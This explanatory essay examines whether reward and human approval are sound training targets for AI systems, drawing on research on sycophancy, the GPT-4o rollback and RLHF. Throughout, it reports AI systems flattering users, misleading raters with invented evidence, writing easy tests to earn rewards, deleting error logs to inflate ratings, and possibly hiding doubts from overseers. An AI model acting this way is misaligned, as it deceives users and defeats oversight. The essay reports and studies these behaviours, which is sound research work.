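Claude Sonnet 4 received no training in these tests, but it read the results as evidence and changed its answer. *Experience Is More Than Reward* argues that Silver and Sutton give too little attention to this kind of learning. When a program fails a test, a reward reduces the failure to a number. An error message might show where the program went wrong, and a colleague might explain why and suggest a rule for next time. A system that received only the number would miss most of what it could have learned.

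This supports the earlier reply that a system can be connected to the world through evidence instead of reward. A rater who sees the test results can give high marks to a strange-looking program that works. But rewarding consequences can also teach a system to cheat, as the loan experiment with MONA showed.

### Letting users choose the measure

Outside games, somebody has to decide what to measure. Silver and Sutton want users to guide this choice. In their fitness example, a user's satisfaction changes how much weight the software gives to each measurement.

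Suppose the software at first calculates the reward by adding the user's daily steps, in thousands, to her hours of sleep. A moderate plan gives her 8,000 steps and 7.5 hours of sleep, for a reward of 15.5. A punishing plan gives her 14,000 steps and 6 hours, for a reward of 20, so the system learns to recommend it. She complains that she is exhausted, and the software makes each hour of sleep count six times as much. The moderate plan's reward is now 53 and the punishing plan's is 50, so the system changes its advice.

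The user only had to report how she felt afterwards, much as someone can judge a cake by tasting it. Her judgement limits the goals the system pursues far more than it limits the methods the system can discover.

But she can only correct problems she notices. If a routine slowly damaged her knees and she felt no pain for ten years, her satisfaction would stay high and the software would keep rewarding the routine. Adding a regular knee scan to the measurements would help, but someone would have to think of it first.

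*Experience Is More Than Reward* argues that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards, which should take priority when two conflict, or how to stop the system from exploiting the resulting reward. Some of their examples also don't clearly separate measurement from approval. Their list of grounded signals includes exam results and profit, but also "likes", which are approval counted by a computer.

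Even in Go, people had to choose how to measure success. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with different scoring rules from those used in its matches, because the usual human rules don't give a well-defined score if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. The choice did no visible harm, since AlphaGo Zero also won under the match rules. Most other activities have no universally accepted rules against which to check the chosen measure.

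### Measures that reward the wrong thing

A reward can leave out human raters and still not be measured in the world. Yang and colleagues describe methods that reward a model for being confident, or for giving an answer that agrees with its other attempts. Suppose a model explains lift ten times and tells the mistaken story of the rejoining air in seven of them. A reward for agreement would teach it to repeat that mistake every time, with no human rater involved.

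A reward measured in the world can still leave out much of what people want. Li and Shi cite a ByteDance study in which leading coding models built the same product feature 900 times. In every combination of model and software, more than 80% of the attempts worked correctly. Scores for qualities such as reliability and ease of maintenance were only 40% to 60% until engineers added further checks. Rewarding correct behaviour alone would have given high scores to a lot of software that wasn't ready to use.

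Reinforcement learning makes such gaps worse because it searches for whatever earns the reward. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model that could earn a reward for passing tests it had written itself learned to write easy ones. Asking users for feedback may not prevent this. *Experience Is More Than Reward* points out that a system that can tell when people are unhappy might learn to avoid what upsets them, but might also learn when they are watching and hide what they would object to.

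Yang and colleagues warn that the problem could grow in systems that set their own tasks and evaluate their own work. The parts of such a system can adapt to one another, so that its rewards keep rising while its performance by any independent standard stays the same or falls. They recommend evaluating the quality of the feedback and the tasks separately from the model's ability. AlphaGo Zero's developers could easily check it independently by playing it against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. A developer would need to follow patients for years to check a system that gives medical advice.

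The choice of measure can also bring back the mistake it was supposed to avoid. In 1980, doctors who blamed ulcers on acid might well have rewarded the assistant for each ulcer that healed within two months. Antibiotics would have earned that reward, but so would acid-reducing drugs, which heal most ulcers without removing the infection. The assistant could have earned nearly the maximum reward by recommending what doctors already prescribed. Many of those patients would have had another ulcer within a year, but this would have affected the reward only if the developer measured relapses. Doctors who considered ulcers a chronic disease would have expected relapses anyway.

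## Objections to human approval as the target of training

Approval could be a poor target for training even if it did not limit what a system could know. A medical assistant that understood ulcers perfectly might still tell patients what they wanted to hear, or serve some patients at the expense of others. It might also change what patients asked for over time, or help them act on values that were already mistaken.

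### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, an assistant went along with it, although it could name Donne when asked who wrote the poem.

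Human raters probably contribute to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. For the 2023 paper "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models", researchers used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how each feature affected which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

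Those assistants are now several generations old, but the problem has continued. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

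Before the launch, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between these two signals. It went with the users and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had helped to cause the problem and then led the company to release the model anyway. The testers' unease was also a human judgement, though, and it was more accurate than the users' approval.

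*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations show where sycophancy occurs but not what causes it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues looked for causes in three datasets of human choices between answers. They count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, because an assistant should agree with a user who is right. An AI grader scored how agreeable each answer was. They found that when one answer was more agreeable than the other, people preferred it about 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the idea that raters simply teach models to flatter.

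A small bias can still matter, because training can amplify it. Suppose a reward model learned only that people choose the agreeable answer 59% of the time. It would score that answer about 0.36 higher than the alternative. A model that began by agreeing half the time would then, by the reweighting formula, end up agreeing 67% of the time with the penalty coefficient β at 0.5, and 97% of the time with β at 0.1. A real reward model also learns that people like accuracy, so an accurate correction can score higher than the agreeable answer, provided that raters recognise it as accurate.

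### Raters who miss mistakes

A system could also gain approval by making its mistakes harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models. One model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. People then judged work the models had produced before and after training. They had three minutes for each question or ten for each program.

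The training made people approve of the work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly ever more correct. People also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
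| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests people thought to run. The judges worked at least as hard as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

But the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the stories off early, so about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the stories. If a model can't work out the right answer and its reward model can't check it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

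Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, the model did little better than guessing, so the missing text made a large difference. They report that the original team defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human judges, and they agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

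The figures in the table therefore probably overstate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people when the reward model has the relevant information. They are a better guide to cases where it doesn't, which are common. For example, someone who asks an AI agent to fix a program may read only its final message.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that when raters see only part of what a system does, RLHF is guaranteed, under certain conditions, to produce *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification*, or both. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its work look better than it is. In overjustification, it does something wasteful to make a good impression.

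Suppose an AI agent backs up a company's files and a rater sees only the log. The backup works 80% of the time. If the agent records its failures, the rater gives 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, for an average of 0.8. An agent that deletes the error messages leaves an empty log after a failure. If the rater thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or failure and gives it 0.5, the average rises to 0.9. Training would favour deleting the messages, although the backups still work only 80% of the time.

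Suppose every backup works, but a rater who sees a one-line log is only 90% sure of that and gives a rating of 0.9. A 300-line log would remove all doubt, but producing it delays everyone's work, which the rater counts as a loss of 0.05, so the rating is 0.95. Training would favour the long log, even though the company would be better off with the short one.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose correcting for what the rater believes. In their example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand seemed to be holding it. A developer who knew about this mistake could treat the approval as evidence that people want the ball grasped, and reward real grasping.

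The theory divides behaviour into features, each of which has some value to the rater. It then uses two equations:

rating = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value)

true worth = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value)

The developer solves the first equation for the values and puts them into the second. Suppose a rater gives 5 to a movement they believe was a slow grasp of the ball, and 7 to one they believe was a quick grasp. Grasping is then worth 5 and speed is worth 2. If the hand in the first movement never touched the ball, that movement was worth 0.

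This works only if the ratings cover enough different beliefs. If the rater thought every movement was a quick grasp, the ratings would show only that grasping and speed are worth 7 together. A quick miss might then be worth 2, 7 or nothing, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't settle which. Lang and colleagues had already shown that feedback from partial observations sometimes determines what a person values, apart from an added constant, and sometimes leaves it ambiguous.

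The idea is attractive because it separates what people want from their factual mistakes. If raters prefer the story about the air rejoining only because they think it is accurate, a developer could reward accuracy and get the facts about wings elsewhere. But the developer would need to know what the raters believe. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can model these beliefs exactly, and suggest using large AI models to build approximate models of them. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this suggestion.

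### Whose approval counts

A developer also has to decide whose approval to use, and even one person's choices can conflict. Someone might prefer answer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is more detailed, and C to A because it is shorter. A reward model can't represent these preferences, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If the person makes each of these choices 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair.

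Groups can have the same problem when every member is consistent. Suppose a patient asks about a frightening diagnosis, and three raters rank three possible answers:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Plain statistics | Gentle summary | Advice to ask a doctor |
| Ben | Gentle summary | Advice to ask a doctor | Plain statistics |
| Carla | Advice to ask a doctor | Plain statistics | Gentle summary |

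By two votes to one, the group prefers the statistics to the summary, the summary to the advice, and the advice to the statistics.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions at once. The rule must give a consistent group ranking whatever the individual rankings are, and it must put X above Y if everyone does. The group's ranking of X and Y must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person can always get their way.

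Rodemann and colleagues discuss keeping only the preferences that everybody shares, but warn that this can discard a lot of information. With these three raters it would leave nothing, because they don't all agree about any pair of answers. Rodemann and colleagues also suggest collecting evidence of how strongly people feel. Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so it wouldn't apply to this evidence, but someone would have to decide how to compare Ana's strong preference with Ben's. The theorem rules out a perfect method of combining preferences, but many imperfect ones are still usable, as they are in elections, where the theorem also applies.

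The choice of raters may matter more in practice than the rule for combining their ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied cases where a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, such as a bad excuse for how they had treated a friend. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, voters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, annotators chose the more agreeable answer less often, by 2.3 points. Training on the Chatbot Arena votes would more strongly reward a system for taking the user's side. The two groups also saw different conversations and had different instructions, so the gap doesn't reflect differences between the raters alone.

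OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that no single default can capture every preference of the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. Adapting the assistant to each user could avoid combining preferences, but it can make sycophancy worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a user profile just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The users and questions were artificial, and the team designed the questions to elicit such agreement, so the increase in everyday use could be quite different.

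### Written principles as a remedy

People whose choices conflict may still agree on principles. Rodemann and colleagues give the example of *transitivity*, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A good argument for the rule is that someone who breaks it might pay a penny to exchange B for A, another to exchange A for C, and a third to exchange C for B, ending up with B again but three pence poorer. People accept the rule but often break it, especially when they have many options. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that a system trained to match these choices would copy people's confusion and neglect their real interests.

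One way of questioning raters keeps the recorded preferences consistent by having the software fill in whatever follows from earlier choices. If a rater picks A over B and B over C, the software records A over C and never asks about that pair. The results can still be arbitrary, because they can depend on the order of the questions. For example, an undecided rater might pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the software asks about the first two pairs, A ranks highest, but if it asks about the last two, B does.

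A principle of honesty addresses sycophancy more directly. Rodemann and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people's preferences during conversations with chatbots differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. Someone might ask for frank criticism of a novel and then give the criticism a thumbs-down, in which case the stated principle is probably the better guide. But people can also be wrong about what they will find useful, as when they ask for thorough answers and then don't read them.

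OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI concluded that it needed strong tests to back up its stated goals. A written principle changes a system's behaviour only as far as developers put it into practice through rewards and tests.

Even without human raters, an AI judge can turn a decent-sounding principle into a reward for agreeing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges reward a small Llama model according to rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The effect was small: the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose rubrics played those values down. The team had deliberately picked values likely to cause this, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

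Somebody also has to write the principles and decide what happens when they conflict. Ana, Ben and Carla might all agree that an assistant should be honest and kind, and still disagree about what to tell the patient. But other people can read written principles and object to them, which is harder to do with thousands of separate ratings.

### Approval that the system helped to create

RLHF treats people's preferences as fixed, but a system's answers can change what its users prefer, and this effect can build up over several rounds of training. Suppose users slightly prefer confident answers, so training makes the answers more confident. Ordinary caution then starts to sound evasive, and users rate it lower. The developer collects new ratings, and the next round of training removes more of the caution. The system matches the latest ratings well throughout, so the developer sees no sign of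 a problem in them.

A system rewarded over a long period could also learn to change people's preferences to get higher ratings. Suppose an investor would rate cautious advice 6 out of 10 every month, for a total of 72 over a year. She rates exciting tips only 5 at first, but after three months she develops a taste for risk and rates them 9. The exciting tips score 15 in the first three months and 81 in the other nine, for a total of 96. A system that maximised the yearly total would learn to give her the tips, even though she wouldn't have wanted them at the start.

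Ordinary RLHF gives little direct incentive to do this, because it scores each answer separately with a reward model that doesn't change during training. MONA would also help, since it doesn't reward a tip for higher ratings that come later. The incentive is stronger for a system that learns from a user's satisfaction over months, like the fitness assistant Silver and Sutton propose.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that any system optimised to fulfil people's intentions will tend to change those intentions, even if it has no goal of gaining power. In their simulations, AI systems drastically changed simulated people's values even when the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were simple learning programs, so the results show that such a process is possible but don't show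 that chatbots are doing it to their users.

Mitelut and colleagues want developers to treat people's long-term control over their own lives as a separate goal, with a penalty for reducing it. They also suggest a fixed limit on how much a system may influence values. People can feel in control when they aren't, so Mitelut and colleagues propose relying increasingly on AI systems to judge whether people are losing control. But people would then need some way to check those judgements.

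Rodemann and colleagues point to another proposal, by Carroll and colleagues in 2024, for modeling how people's preferences can change as they interact with a changing AI system. A developer using such a model might predict that exciting tips would increase the investor's taste for risk. But someone would still have to decide whether to judge the tips by what she wanted in January or in December.

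Some changes in preference are improvements. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's games came to appreciate plans they would previously have rejected. A ban on influencing preferences would also rule out teaching. A better test is whether the person would have agreed to the change beforehand if they had known how it would come about. This test would allow the change in the grandmasters, who agreed to study AlphaZero's moves, but not the change in an investor who never agreed to become a gambler.

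### Mistaken values

People can be consistent, well informed about the facts and free of outside influence, and still have bad values. An assistant trained in 1800 on the approval of slave owners would have defended slavery.

One reason to doubt present-day values comes from evolution. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains it with an analogy. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* apply the same reasoning to values. Natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and it had no tendency to favour moral truth. According to these arguments, our values are therefore unjustified, even if some of them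 happen to be right.

Some versions of the argument apply only to particular values, such as favouring our own species or wanting revenge, while others apply to every moral belief. The narrower versions are more plausible and are stronger objections to approval in particular. If raters care too little about animals because of how humans evolved, a system trained on their approval will probably inherit the bias. The broadest version is also an objection to every alternative to approval. A developer who chose to align a system with "whatever is truly right" would rely on a moral judgement about which standard to use, and the argument would undermine that judgement too.

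One reply is to aim for people's informed preferences instead, where being informed includes knowing how evolution shaped their values. A rater who learned why people favour their own species might then give that preference less weight. Another reply comes from *constructivism*, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain kind of reflection would produce from people's own attitudes. On this view, evolution can't have led all our values away from the moral facts, because those facts depend on our attitudes. Similarly, evolution can't have misled everyone about etiquette, because people's attitudes determine what counts as polite.

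Dale and Saad think constructivism gives only partial protection. Someone might believe that wasting food is always wrong, but give up that belief after reflecting on where it came from. The belief would then have been mistaken by the constructivist's own standard. Constructivism is also a belief about morality, and evolution may have shaped it too.

Dale and Saad doubt that ordinary human feedback would teach a system to handle arguments that could change its values well, because most raters have no training in the subject and the experts disagree. But a system that never encountered such an argument during training might change its values suddenly when it did. Dale and Saad think it is safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, because one wrong change could make a safe and powerful system dangerous. They suggest using human feedback to train systems to ask a person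 before taking any high-stakes action, which makes the outcome depend on human approval again.

They also propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. For example, they imagine three copies of GPT-4 playing a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. A tester shows them invented evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad, then asks them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly bigger budget. A single vote against would prevent the killing.

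This could stop one bad argument from persuading everyone, but Dale and Saad concede that inaction isn't always safe, for instance when driving on a motorway. AI systems may also make the same mistakes as each other. In the study of AI safety questions described earlier, two models' errors were more alike than a model's and a person's were.

#### Whether alignment training could distort philosophy

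Some people in AI safety worry that alignment training could make a system worse at reasoning about values. Philosophers haven't settled what values are, so a careful thinker should be unsure about them. Several serious views imply that doing what people want is sometimes wrong, including moral realism, which holds that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. A system that took such views seriously couldn't be certain that it ought to serve people.

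Training that rewards loyalty could discourage the reasoning that leads to this doubt. A system might come to deny that any independent moral truths exist, because that belief fits most easily with serving people. It might say that ethics is uncertain but never doubt its own values. Or it might hide its doubts, which would limit what it reports and create a safety problem.

This conjecture about how training would affect reasoning isn't based on experiments. It also applies to more than approval, since written principles that demanded loyalty could have the same effect. A system that is unsure whether it should serve people need not act against them. A civil servant may think a law is unjust, say so and continue to apply it while others debate whether to change it.

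A developer could also have one system investigate moral philosophy without acting on its conclusions, while others just follow instructions. It isn't clear whether the conflict would return once people used the first system's conclusions to guide the others.

#### Who could certify a better standard

Suppose an AI system concluded that the suffering of farm animals matters far more than most people think. The system might be right, or its reasoning might contain an error that nobody had noticed. No experiment can show how much an animal's suffering matters, whereas doctors can test whether antibiotics cure ulcers by treating some patients and seeing who recovers. People would have to judge the system's argument themselves or rely on another judge, whom they would choose using their own values.

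This is a good reason to keep human judgement as part of the standard for values, even where measurement would be a better standard for facts. But the judgement has to be able to change in response to a good argument. A system trained on quick ratings from people who dislike hearing that their dinner involved cruelty would learn to leave that argument out, and they would not get the chance to think about it.
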